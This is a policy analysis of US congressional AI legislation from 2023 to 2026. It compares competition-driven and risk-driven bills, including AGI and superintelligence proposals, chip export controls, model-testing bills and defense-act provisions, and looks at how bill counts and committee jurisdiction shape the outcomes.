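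Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made the proposal closest to a later bill. He distinguished a commercial race with China from a race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risks that people would lose control of AI or use it as a weapon. Three months later Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a program that would test for both risks, partly through classified evaluations. They may not have got the idea from Beall, since Romney's group had already called for oversight of AI that could help people build weapons.

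### The 2026 texts

Harrigan's amendment would fill several gaps in Section 1535. It would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's chief AI officer, with its own hiring rules. At least half of its technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience. Staff would run war games and write response plans for AI crises. They would also study how to keep the most dangerous AI systems from spreading, perhaps by borrowing the rules for nuclear secrets. Generals and admirals would take courses on AGI, including the problem of controlling it.

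The amendment defines AGI in law but also directs the Pentagon to write its own definitions for several tiers of AGI, based on abilities such as helping to make weapons, deceiving people or producing more powerful AI. This is sensible for an unsettled term because officials could revise the tiers without a new law.

Harrigan also wanted the Pentagon to assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI, much like the Manhattan Project to which Torres had compared the race. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also contemplates a government takeover of AI development, but to prevent or control superintelligence. Harrigan's main concern was China, and his amendment would have a special unit track Chinese progress toward AGI.

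An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee gets a floor vote only if the committee allows it, and it is unclear whether Harrigan's amendment got one. Basumallik and colleagues' July 2026 summary of the FY2027 drafts lists provisions on autonomous weapons, buying AI and rivals' capabilities, but no AGI initiative.

Sanders and Casar's bill is the only one of the five that would ban the technology it names. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors also want to use export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world (press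 release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*), whereas the chip bills would use them to keep the United States ahead.

Sources differ on when Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) is dated Thursday, 3 September, but the Los Angeles Times story is dated Wednesday, 23 September. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* supports the later date, since it refers to a statement that Sanders issued on a Wednesday.

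The exact definition matters a great deal in a bill with prison sentences. A model that did most office work as well as a typical professional but couldn't alter itself would be AGI under S. 2604. It would not be superintelligence under S. 2938 unless an easy change would let it modify itself. Harrigan's definition would cover it only if it also matched experts in a wide range of fields such as cyberattacks and biology. Sanders and Casar's ban probably wouldn't apply, because the model would match people but not exceed them, though the pause on advanced AI might.

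S. 2604 excludes narrow systems, so it wouldn't cover a specialized biology model that could design a virus able to kill most of humanity but couldn't do anything else. Under the press release's wording, the model might be illegal because it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". The Los Angeles Times describes a system able to "plan and execute" that destruction, which a model that only designs viruses couldn't do.

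Developers would also have trouble knowing in advance whether they were breaking the law, because they often discover what a model can do only after training it. S. 2938 is easier to follow because developers can calculate beforehand whether a training run will pass its computing threshold. To deal with the uncertainty, Sanders and Casar would have the new department monitor systems at every stage and remove dangerous capabilities. Officials would have to recognize those capabilities early, which is the problem S. 2938's testing program is meant to study.

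### What naming AGI shows about a sponsor

A sponsor whose bill names AGI probably thinks it is plausible enough to plan for, but the word alone doesn't show when the sponsor expects AGI or whether he fears it. Rounds wanted the Pentagon to consider loans and purchase commitments for AGI, so he apparently saw it as worth having. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence includes "unprecedented risks to humanity", so they treated it as a danger.

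The enacted text supports few conclusions about lawmakers' views. A vote for the whole defense act reveals almost nothing about a member's views on one committee. Negotiators may have removed AGI from the committee's name because they doubted the idea, or because they wanted the committee to also consider other kinds of advanced AI. Neither Kraus nor DefenseScoop reports their reasons.

Leaving out the term "AGI" is also weak evidence that a lawmaker does not believe in AGI. S. 2938 never mentions AGI, yet it assumes that AI is approaching human level. Moran did not mention AGI by name at the June hearing, but he agreed with Beall that the United States should treat AI capable of building its own successors as a "critical red line".

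## Which kind of bill advanced: counting by framing and progress

Some observers, though not all, think competition bills on AI did better than risk bills in Congress from 2023 to 2025. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate, while the testing bills never got a committee vote. Transformer noted that even the House hearing most concerned with AGI was mostly about beating China.

Another view is that neither kind of bill won. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this some support, since none of the laws it reviewed gave the government broad power to regulate AI. Blackburn went further in July 2025, telling the Senate that Congress had proven it could not legislate on emerging technology.

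A third view is that each side mainly blocked the others' proposals. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) comes closest to this view for state laws, suggesting that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI rules without much reducing the number of AI laws. Supporters of preemption may therefore have got part of what they wanted without winning the vote.

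Counting bills should help decide between these views, but none of the main published counts separates competition bills from risk bills, and their totals for AI bills differ.

### What the published counts measure

The most cited figures come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It counts bills in Congress that contain the term "artificial intelligence". Members proposed 171 in 2023 and 221 in 2024, nearly three times the 2022 figure. Four became law in 2024, or about 1.8 percent of that year's total, although some of the four may have been introduced earlier. AI bills as a group therefore passed at about the same rate as all bills in that Congress, which was 1.7 percent.

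Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 25 American AI laws for 2016–2025, fewer than the 27 the previous edition counted for 2016–2024, because the method changed. The new figures come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. According to Our World in Data, the database's staff search for terms such as "machine learning" as well as "artificial intelligence", check the results by hand, and count each law once. They leave out proposed bills, so the newer edition can't show which bills failed.

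The Congressional Research Service found that members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since January 2017, and that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those laws were defense or spending acts that included AI provisions. The report excludes AI chips and export controls, so it is a poor guide to the chip bills.

The AGORA database, which ETO runs at Georgetown's CSET, holds more than 1,000 AI laws and policies from around the world. Its staff split long laws into sections and record each AI section separately. They found 37 such sections in the FY2026 defense act and report that most AI provisions Congress has passed are in defense acts.

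The *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* from the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, collects AI bills introduced in the 118th Congress. MIT Technology Review used it to examine more than 120 of them. The law firm Mintz (2023) found that over 100 bills had mentioned AI by September 2023, but its tracker includes only the "dozens" that mainly concerned AI regulation or would set up significant AI programs.

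The American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility studied the largest academic sample, 1,804 state and federal bills (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). They picked the bills by keyword and used computational methods to look for trends (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026, *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*). Because the sample includes state bills, its total can't be compared with the totals of the other samples.

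| Count | What it includes | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | Bills in Congress containing "artificial intelligence" | 221 proposed and 4 passed in 2024 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | Enacted national laws, each counted once | 25 US laws, 2016–2025 |
| Congressional Research Service | Bills containing the term since January 2017 | Hundreds introduced, fewer than 30 enacted by May 2025 |
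| ETO | Each AI section of a law, counted separately | 37 sections in the FY2026 defense act |
| Brennan Center | AI bills in the 118th Congress | More than 120 in MIT Technology Review's count |
| Mintz | Bills mainly about AI | Dozens, out of over 100 that mention it |
| ACLU and CNTR | State and federal bills chosen by keyword | 1,804, from 2023 to April 2025 |

### Why the totals differ

The FY2026 defense act can add one item or dozens to a count of AI legislation, depending on the unit. Stanford's researchers would record it as one law, Basumallik and colleagues found nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, and ETO found 37 AI sections. ETO's total includes sections on storing biological data for AI research and on a working group for small drones, which a stricter reader might leave out.

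Keyword searches can also miscount bills, because a bill can mention AI in passing or affect it without using the term. A search for "artificial intelligence" would probably miss the export licensing act that Trump signed in August 2025, though the act can cover sales of AI chips.

Counting companion bills separately inflates the number of failures, because normally at most one of a pair becomes law. The Chip Security Act, for example, has one number in the House and another in the Senate, so a tracker that counts bill numbers would record two bills for one proposal.

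Reintroduced bills also affect the count. The Senate passed the Take It Down Act in December 2024, but that Congress ended before the House voted on it. The bill was reintroduced and became law in 2025, so the same proposal would count as a failure in 2023–2024 and as a law in 2025.

A bill can also appear to stall while its proposal becomes law through another bill. Congressional Digest's *Congressional Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 13 AI bills introduced in September 2025. One was Representative Ronny Jackson's H.R. 5466, which would let the defense secretary set up a national AI institute. Three months later Congress enacted Section 224 of the defense act, which allows one or more such institutes. The House may have had the provision in its defense bill before Jackson introduced his, so it is unclear whether his bill led to the law. Still, someone who followed only H.R.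 5466 would conclude that Congress had ignored the idea.

### How others sort the bills

Published categories don't match the competition and risk groups either. IDDP's *Federal legislative proposals pertaining to generative AI* (2023), from George Washington University, separated "near-term risks", such as discrimination and loss of privacy, from "existential risks", such as AGI that escapes human control. It had no heading for competition with China. Seven months into the 118th Congress, the bills mentioned both kinds of risk but took what IDDP called "a scattered approach".

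The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, sorts bills into five categories by intent in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. The "Mitigating Harms" category includes a bill on copyright notices for training data, one on children's use of chatbots, and one requiring employers to report layoffs linked to AI. Counting every bill in this category as a risk bill would make risk bills seem common, though few of them concern losing control of advanced AI.

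The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) from the law firm Steptoe groups bills by subject and by whom they would bind. It lists Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China under "Restrictions on Developers", next to a ban on pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data. That heading is reasonable because the bill would restrict American developers, but Hawley's stated purpose was to keep American AI out of China's reach. A reader who used Steptoe's headings to compare competition bills with risk bills would put one of the bills most hostile to China in the wrong group.

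Some bills are hard to classify under any scheme. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, describes Cruz's SANDBOX Act as the first bill in his plan to strengthen American leadership in AI. The bill would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules, but it would not restrict exports, require tests or override state laws. It counts as a competition bill only if general talk of leadership is enough to qualify.

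### A ladder of progress

A fairer comparison needs one rule for sorting bills and another for measuring how far they got. The sorting rule is the one already described: a bill belongs to the group that matches the purpose stated in its text. The measure of progress is the highest stage it reached:

- **Introduced:** a member introduced the bill, and nothing more is on record.
- **Hearing:** a committee held a hearing on the bill itself.
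- **Reported:** a committee voted to send the bill to the full chamber, whether or not it later filed a written report.
- **Passed one chamber:** the House or the Senate passed the text, alone or as part of a larger bill.
- **Enacted inside another law:** a larger law does most of what the bill would have done.
- **Enacted alone:** the bill became law under its own title.

Companion bills count as one proposal, and a reintroduced bill keeps the highest stage it reached in any Congress since 2023.

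Deciding whether a law does "most of what the bill would have done" takes some judgment. Section 1535 of the defense act keeps most of Rounds's bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI, so his bill counts as enacted. Gottheimer's device bill stays at the first stage because it would cover executive agencies generally, while Section 1532 removes DeepSeek's AI from only one department. By the same rule, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, doesn't count as enacted. It would bar federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The FY2025 defense act includes a policy statement on keeping humans involved in those decisions, but the statement doesn't bar spending.

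The hearing stage is the hardest to apply because committees usually hold AI hearings on a topic rather than a single bill. None of the fifteen bills below has a hearing as its furthest stage. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition counts 18 witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. From 2017 to 2025, general AI governance drew 113 witnesses and national security and defense drew 74, so a lack of hearings doesn't explain why the testing bills stalled.

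### Four bills that help to test the scheme

Two competition-driven bills would have extended export controls beyond physical chips. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act in May 2024. It would have clearly authorized the Commerce Department to require export licenses for advanced AI models. The bill defined these models partly by dangerous abilities, such as helping people make weapons or evading human control through deception. The testing bills address the same dangers, but McCaul's bill aimed to keep such models from foreign adversaries. Publishers of open-weight models feared that the department would use the authority against them. The committee approved the bill 43 to 3 two weeks after its introduction, but the full House never voted on it.

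The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to foreign customers who rent restricted chips over the internet. Location checks can't detect this kind of access. The House passed the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act. Lawler reintroduced it in 2025, and the House passed it again in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22.

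The Future of AI Innovation Act is harder to classify because it combined AI testing with support for research. Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in April 2024 with Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. It would have written the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, into law, directed it to develop voluntary standards and tests, and provided for shared research facilities and prize competitions. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, but it got no floor vote. Lieu revived part of the bill in his American Leadership in AI Act of 2026, which would establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation and authorize $10 million for it in fiscal 2027, according to the American Action Forum.

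Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the Take It Down Act. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a report. The bill nearly became law in 2024. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May.

### Fifteen bills compared

| Bill or proposal | Group | Highest stage by end of 2025 | Latest stage known |
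|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | Competition | Reported, May 2024 | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Competition | Passed House, September 2024 | Passed House again, January 2026 |
| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act | Competition | Introduced | In committee, July 2026 |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Competition | Introduced | In committee, July 2026 |
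| Chip Security Act | Competition | Introduced | Reported in the House, March 2026; also in the Senate's FY2027 defense bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Competition | Passed Senate inside the defense bill, October 2025 | Left out of the final FY2026 act |
| Outbound investment limits (COINS Act) | Competition | Enacted inside the FY2026 defense act | Law |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act | Risk | Introduced | Lapsed, January 2025 |
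| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Risk | Introduced | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Risk | Introduced | Introduced, as of February 2026 |
| Ten-year moratorium in H.R. 1 | Preemption | Passed House, May 2025 | Struck by Senate, July 2025 |
| American AI Leadership and Uniformity Act | Preemption | Introduced | No later stage found |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | None | Reported, July 2024 | Lapsed, January 2025 |
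| Take It Down Act | None | Enacted alone, May 2025 | Law |
| AGI Steering Committee bill (S. 2604) | None | Enacted inside the FY2026 defense act | Law |

The outbound investment limits, the least known of the competition measures, became law. According to ETO's summary, they let the Treasury Department prohibit Americans from investing in certain foreign AI systems and other advanced technologies, or require them to report such investments. Violators face civil penalties and may have to sell what they bought.

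Four of the seven competition-driven bills got past introduction by the end of 2025, but none of the three risk-driven bills did. The gap widened in 2026, when a House committee approved the Chip Security Act and the House passed Lawler's bill again. These numbers are small, however. If four of the ten bills had been picked at random to advance, there would have been a one-in-six chance that none of them was risk-driven.

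The results also depend on which fifteen bills are counted, and well-known bills are often well known because they advanced. On the day it approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, the Senate Commerce Committee also approved Senator John Thune's Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which would have required risk assessments for AI in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. Thune's bill was about particular uses of AI more than advanced systems, but counting it as risk-driven would mean that one of four risk-driven bills moved past introduction, rather than none of three.

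The table also gives some support to the third view, that each side blocked the others. The Senate struck the moratorium after the House had passed it, and negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act after the Senate had passed it. But the table doesn't show who was responsible for either defeat, or whether the same people opposed both measures. Most of the other bills stalled in committee, as most bills do, which can happen without organized opposition.

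### Why having no laws means little

It is tempting to compare the groups by laws alone. Suppose each bill has a 2 percent chance of becoming law, slightly above the rate for the 118th Congress. Each then has a 98 percent chance of failing, and the chance that ten bills all fail is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

At a 2 percent enactment rate, a set of ten bills would produce no laws about 82 percent of the time, even if Congress had nothing against them. The chance of seeing no laws would fall below 5 percent only with at least 149 bills, and none of the groups has anywhere near that many.

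If Congress favored competition bills enough to give each a 4 percent chance of becoming law, twice that of a risk bill, ten competition bills would still all fail about 66 percent of the time. The chance that ten bills of each kind would all fail is 0.66 × 0.82, or about 54 percent, so more than half the time the number of laws would not show even this large a preference.

A two percent enactment rate is also too high for bills introduced in 2025, because their two-year Congress was less than half over when the year ended. Congress enacted 72 laws in 2025, about 0.7 percent of the bills introduced that year. At that rate, there is a 93 percent chance that none of ten bills would become law. The rate is always low early in a Congress. In March 2024, more than halfway through the 118th Congress, PolitiFact reported that 42 of 11,877 bills had become law, or 0.4 percent, and the rate later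 quadrupled.

The general completion rate has also been falling. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 338 completed measures out of 13,557 in the 2017–2018 Congress, or 2.5 percent, and 275 out of 19,315 in 2023–2024, or 1.4 percent. The 2023–2024 rate is lower than the 1.7 percent for bills alone because LegiScan's totals include resolutions that can't become law. An AI bill from 2024 therefore started with worse odds than a similar bill six years earlier.

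The calculation assumes that bills succeed or fail independently, but one committee chair can stall several at once, and ACLU and CNTR found that AI bills often borrow language from one another. Ten related bills are more like five or six separate attempts, so the chance that all ten fail is higher than 82 percent.

Earlier stages give more information because more bills reach them. Committees reported only about 5 percent of the bills introduced in 2025. At that rate, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of ten ordinary bills would be reported, so three risk bills stuck at introduction aren't much evidence of special hostility. Four of the seven competition bills got further, which is far above the usual rate, but much of the difference is probably because the table includes only prominent bills.

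### Recoding two doubtful bills

The Future of AI Innovation Act and the Take It Down Act fall outside the main groups if their purposes are read strictly. The first was officially about standards, research and innovation, and the second is about published images rather than advanced systems. Either could reasonably count as risk-driven. Through the first, Cantwell and Young wanted to make permanent a safety institute that existed to test advanced models, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act partly to prevent harm from AI.

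| Coding | Competition-driven bills past introduction | Risk-driven bills past introduction | Laws, competition to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reading | 4 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 1 to 0 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act counts as risk | 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 1 to 0 |
| Take It Down Act counts as risk too | 4 of 7 | 2 of 5 | 1 to 1 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act counts as competition | 5 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 1 to 0 |

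Competition bills have a clear lead, but recoding two bills would leave the groups tied on laws enacted, with competition only narrowly ahead on progress. The risk group's only law would then be about fake and stolen intimate images, not loss of control of AI. The Future of AI Innovation Act could also move from risk to competition, since its sponsors presented it partly as a way to keep the United States in the lead, and that would widen the gap again.

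Under every way of counting, no bill requiring developers of advanced AI to submit to federal tests had moved past introduction by the end of 2025, while bills to restrict foreign access to American technology or money had reached every stage except enactment as a separate law. The broader claim that competition bills did better than risk bills does not hold under every count.

Congress did require the Defense Department to test AI. Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (ETO AGORA, 2025), the department must write standard test procedures for AI models and assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and a failure in the computer system it runs on could do serious damage. A count by method would record this provision as a success for testing, but its stated purpose includes "enablement of the rapid development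 or procurement" of AI models for the department, and it places no duty on developers whose models the Pentagon doesn't use.

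## Did committees and must-pass bills decide the outcome?

Competition-driven and risk-driven bills mostly went to different committees, so the difference in how far they got may have little to do with their arguments. If the committee that handles chip exports approves more bills than the committees that handle model testing, export bills will get further whatever their sponsors say about China. Must-pass bills could have a similar effect. The Armed Services committees write the defense bill (NDAA), which gives them a chance every year to turn their own ideas about AI into law.

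### Who handles which part of AI

| Subject | House committee and chairs | Senate committee and chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of chips and other technology | Foreign Affairs: Michael McCaul in 2023–2024, then Brian Mast | Banking: Sherrod Brown in 2023–2024, then Tim Scott |
| Testing of commercial AI models | Energy and Commerce: Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then Brett Guthrie. Science: Frank Lucas, then Brian Babin | Commerce: Maria Cantwell, then Ted Cruz |
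| Military AI | Armed Services: Mike Rogers throughout | Armed Services: Jack Reed, then Roger Wicker |

Republicans ran the House throughout, and Democrats ran the Senate until January 2025.

A bill's subject largely determines how many committee chairs can block it. Chip bills usually go to one committee in each chamber. The Senate text of the Chip Security Act, for example, lists Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs as the "appropriate congressional committees". A testing bill can go to two House committees, as the FRONTIER Act did. Bills on the Pentagon's use of AI go to the Armed Services committees, whose leaders also negotiate the final defense bill.

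Committee leaders protect their jurisdictions. After the November 2026 elections, some of the Democrats about to take over House committees lobbied against creating a select panel on AI for this reason, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Select committees don't necessarily have power over bills. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote the longest report on DeepSeek but could only recommend legislation for other committees to approve.

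### What the chairs let through

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved bills on chip and AI exports by huge margins under both of its chairs, McCaul and Mast. Under McCaul, it approved the ENFORCE Act, on exports of AI models, in 2024. The act was one of many bills aimed at China, and the committee's *Countering China in the 118th Congress* (2024) also lists measures on submarine sales to Australia and on China's status as a developing country. Under Mast, the committee approved three major chip bills between January and April 2026. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) announced the approval of the last one, the MATCH Act, which aims to keep China from getting chipmaking machines made by the United States and its allies.

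The Senate Commerce Committee's change of chair from Cantwell to Cruz probably hurt Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, S. 2938. Under Cantwell, the committee approved two bills on AI risks and standards on a single day in July 2024. Under Cruz, who was leading the effort to stop states from regulating AI, it had not voted on S. 2938 by the end of 2025. But neither of the 2024 bills would have required developers to submit advanced models for federal testing, so S. 2938 might have stalled under Cantwell too.

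Two competition-driven bills stalled in other committees. Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China went to Senate Judiciary, and Gottheimer's ban on DeepSeek went to House Oversight. Neither got a markup, even though both targeted China, Hawley sits on Judiciary, and Gottheimer's bill had sponsors from both parties. Hawley's bill was extreme enough to stall anywhere, but Gottheimer's was modest.

Meanwhile, the Armed Services committees made steady progress on a danger of AI that has little to do with competition. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues trace how Congress tightened its oversight of the directive in three successive defense acts:

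- The FY2024 act made the Pentagon brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.
- The FY2025 act required yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.
- The FY2026 act requires written notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives the directive's review process, with the reasons.

These measures are weak because they only require information and don't forbid any weapon. But Congress enacted one every year, while risk-driven bills on commercial AI stayed in committee. That favors the committee explanation over the view that Congress acts only on arguments about China. The measures also bind only the Pentagon, so AI companies had little reason to oppose them.

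### The Safety Institute bill of 2024

The best chance for a law on AI testing came in late 2024. The Commerce Department had created the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, without a statute, so a later administration could close it. Cantwell and Young's Future of AI Innovation Act would have established the institute in law. Cantwell chaired the committee that had to approve the bill, and two of the bill's four original sponsors were Republicans.

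In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a similar bill by Obernolte, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a center for AI standards and testing within the Commerce Department. In October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including several of the largest AI developers, asked Congress to pass legislation establishing such a center by the end of the year.

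Neither chamber voted on either bill. The FY2025 defense act became law in December 2024 without a provision for the institute, and both bills lapsed in January 2025. Cruz then replaced Cantwell as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

Committee approval in both chambers was not enough to pass these bills, even though they also had industry support and a sponsor who chaired a committee, and their tests would have been voluntary. They lacked floor time and a place in a larger bill. The two chambers would also have had to reconcile different texts in the few weeks after an election, when Republicans who disliked the idea could wait until their party controlled the Senate.

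Rounds's bill to create a Pentagon committee on AGI did much better in 2025, even without a committee vote, because its subject belonged to the committees that write the defense bill. For a modest AI measure, having a subject those committees handle seems to have mattered more than a successful markup.

### One draft, eleven bills

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft faced a different version of the jurisdiction problem because it covered subjects ranging from teacher training to rules for the most powerful models. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026).

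A simple calculation shows why that is a bad position. Suppose that each of eight committees has an 80 percent chance of finishing its work before the Congress ends, and that the committees act independently. The chance that all eight finish is:

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

The Speaker can set deadlines or send a bill to the floor without waiting for every committee, so the true chance is higher. But Speakers usually do this only for bills they want to pass.

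The draft was therefore split into eleven bills. The Science Committee cleared its share in July, but Saxena's article is inconsistent about how many bills that was. It first reports that all eleven cleared the committee, then describes bills going to different committees by subject. The FRONTIER Act, which contained the safety rules, went mainly to Energy and Commerce and was still waiting for a hearing in September. None of the bills had reached the House floor by then. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process."

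Splitting a bill lets its less contested parts advance before the most contested one. Research grants and teacher training are popular, and they might have helped the safety rules pass in a single package. On its own, the FRONTIER Act had to win support for its audits and its limits on state laws. Obernolte hoped to recombine the parts for a floor vote in December 2026, but by 1 December he had still not agreed to Trahan's rewrite of the safety bill.

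Saxena also reports that on 16 September Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. An AI bill that clears its House committees still needs the majority's leaders to schedule it.

### How the chambers write the defense bill

The defense bill avoids most of these obstacles. Each chamber's Armed Services committee writes its own version, usually in the spring or summer, and members propose amendments on the floor. The leaders of the two committees then settle the differences, in recent years mostly through private talks instead of a formal conference committee. Each chamber then holds a single up-or-down vote on the agreed text.

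The same four men led the talks in 2025 and 2026. Rogers, an Alabama Republican, and Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, chaired the two committees. Adam Smith, a Washington Democrat, and Reed were the senior Democrats. Smith and Reed are in line to become chairs in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The negotiators have wide discretion. By custom, they consult the leaders of other committees before accepting a provision on those committees' subjects, and a firm objection usually keeps it out. Many provisions that fall mainly under other committees still get in, including the FY2026 act's sections on technology at the State Department and on AI in the intelligence agencies, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes. But Congress left out an extension of the 2015 law that lets companies and the government share information about cyberattacks,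 and that law expired on 30 January 2026.

A provision can be dropped or weakened even when both chambers have approved it. Both versions of the FY2027 bill would give the armed forces more freedom to repair their own equipment, but in November 2026 Rogers doubted that major changes would reach the final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. A provision in only one version is in a weaker position because its supporters have to win over negotiators from the other chamber.

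### How the GAIN AI Act got in and fell out

Only the Senate version of the FY2026 defense bill included Banks and Warren's GAIN AI Act. They offered it as an amendment, so they didn't need a Banking Committee vote. The Senate passed the whole bill 77–20 on 9 October, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). That vote is weak evidence of support for GAIN, since few senators would reject a defense bill over one amendment about chips.

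The House version had no provision like GAIN. At the start of December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* cited two sources who said the negotiators were not expected to include it. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by Transport Topics, confirmed that the final text left GAIN out and that both Nvidia and the White House had opposed it. Supporters turned to the SAFE Act, which would write the existing limits on chip sales to China into law.

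Another Senate amendment, the FIGHT China Act by Texas Republican John Cornyn, would stop Americans from investing in Chinese AI, quantum computing and other technologies with military uses. Like GAIN, it was in the Senate's defense bill but not the House's, and members introduced it in both chambers. One of Nextgov/FCW's sources was "pretty optimistic and confident" that it would survive, and the final act limits such investments under another name.

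Both measures were aimed at China and were in the same bill, under the same negotiators, in the same month, so neither the choice of bill nor the argument about competition can explain why only one survived. Committee jurisdiction might. In the House, the Financial Services Committee has the main say over investment rules and Foreign Affairs handles export controls, so different chairs could have objected. But Foreign Affairs, which Mast chairs, approved nearly every chip bill it considered in 2026, so it is an unlikely source of opposition. Resistance from Nvidia and the White House is the more obvious difference.

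### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, the same month the negotiators dropped GAIN and the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The bill would require a Commerce Department license to export certain chips, reexport them or transfer them within a foreign country. It would also let Congress block licenses for countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

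The arms sales model gives Congress little power to block a sale. The president tells Congress about a large sale in advance, and Congress can stop it by passing a joint resolution. But the president can veto the resolution, so blocking a sale he supports takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. A similar rule for chips would mainly give members notice of sales and time to put public pressure on the administration.

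Sacks and the right-wing activist Laura Loomer opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it anyway on 21 January 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, as Roll Call (2026) reported. By late November a revised version went much further and would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and bar Chinese companies from using them remotely, so it would not depend on Congress overriding a veto.

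### The Chip Security Act reaches the defense bill

Huizenga had also tried to add the act to the defense bill, drafting an amendment in August 2025. It is unclear whether House leaders allowed a vote on the amendment, and neither the House's FY2026 bill nor the final law included the act.

The Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the separate bill, the Chip Security Act, on 26 March 2026, along with 19 other measures. Bloomberg Government reported that afternoon that the committee had approved it by voice vote, but Rep. Bill Huizenga's office announced in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee* that the vote was 42–0.

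The official record matches Huizenga's account. The bill tracker FastDemocracy reproduces the House's action line, which lists approval "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", meaning a recorded vote. Both accounts may still be accurate. House committees often approve a bill by voice and then hold a recorded vote later in the meeting if a member asks for one. Bloomberg's article may have appeared between the two votes.

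CBO published its cost estimate on 1 May, a routine step before a floor vote, but FastDemocracy lists no House action after the committee acted. After a 42–0 committee vote, the bill seemed well suited to the fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote in the House. The delay suggests that the committee was not the main obstacle.

Supporters went back to the defense bill. The Senate's FY2027 version contains the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, according to The Korea Times. By mid-October the House had passed its own version, while the Senate's was still the one its Armed Services Committee had written (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The committee therefore seems to have put the chip bills in. That is a stronger start than GAIN had, because the committee's leaders take part in the final talks.

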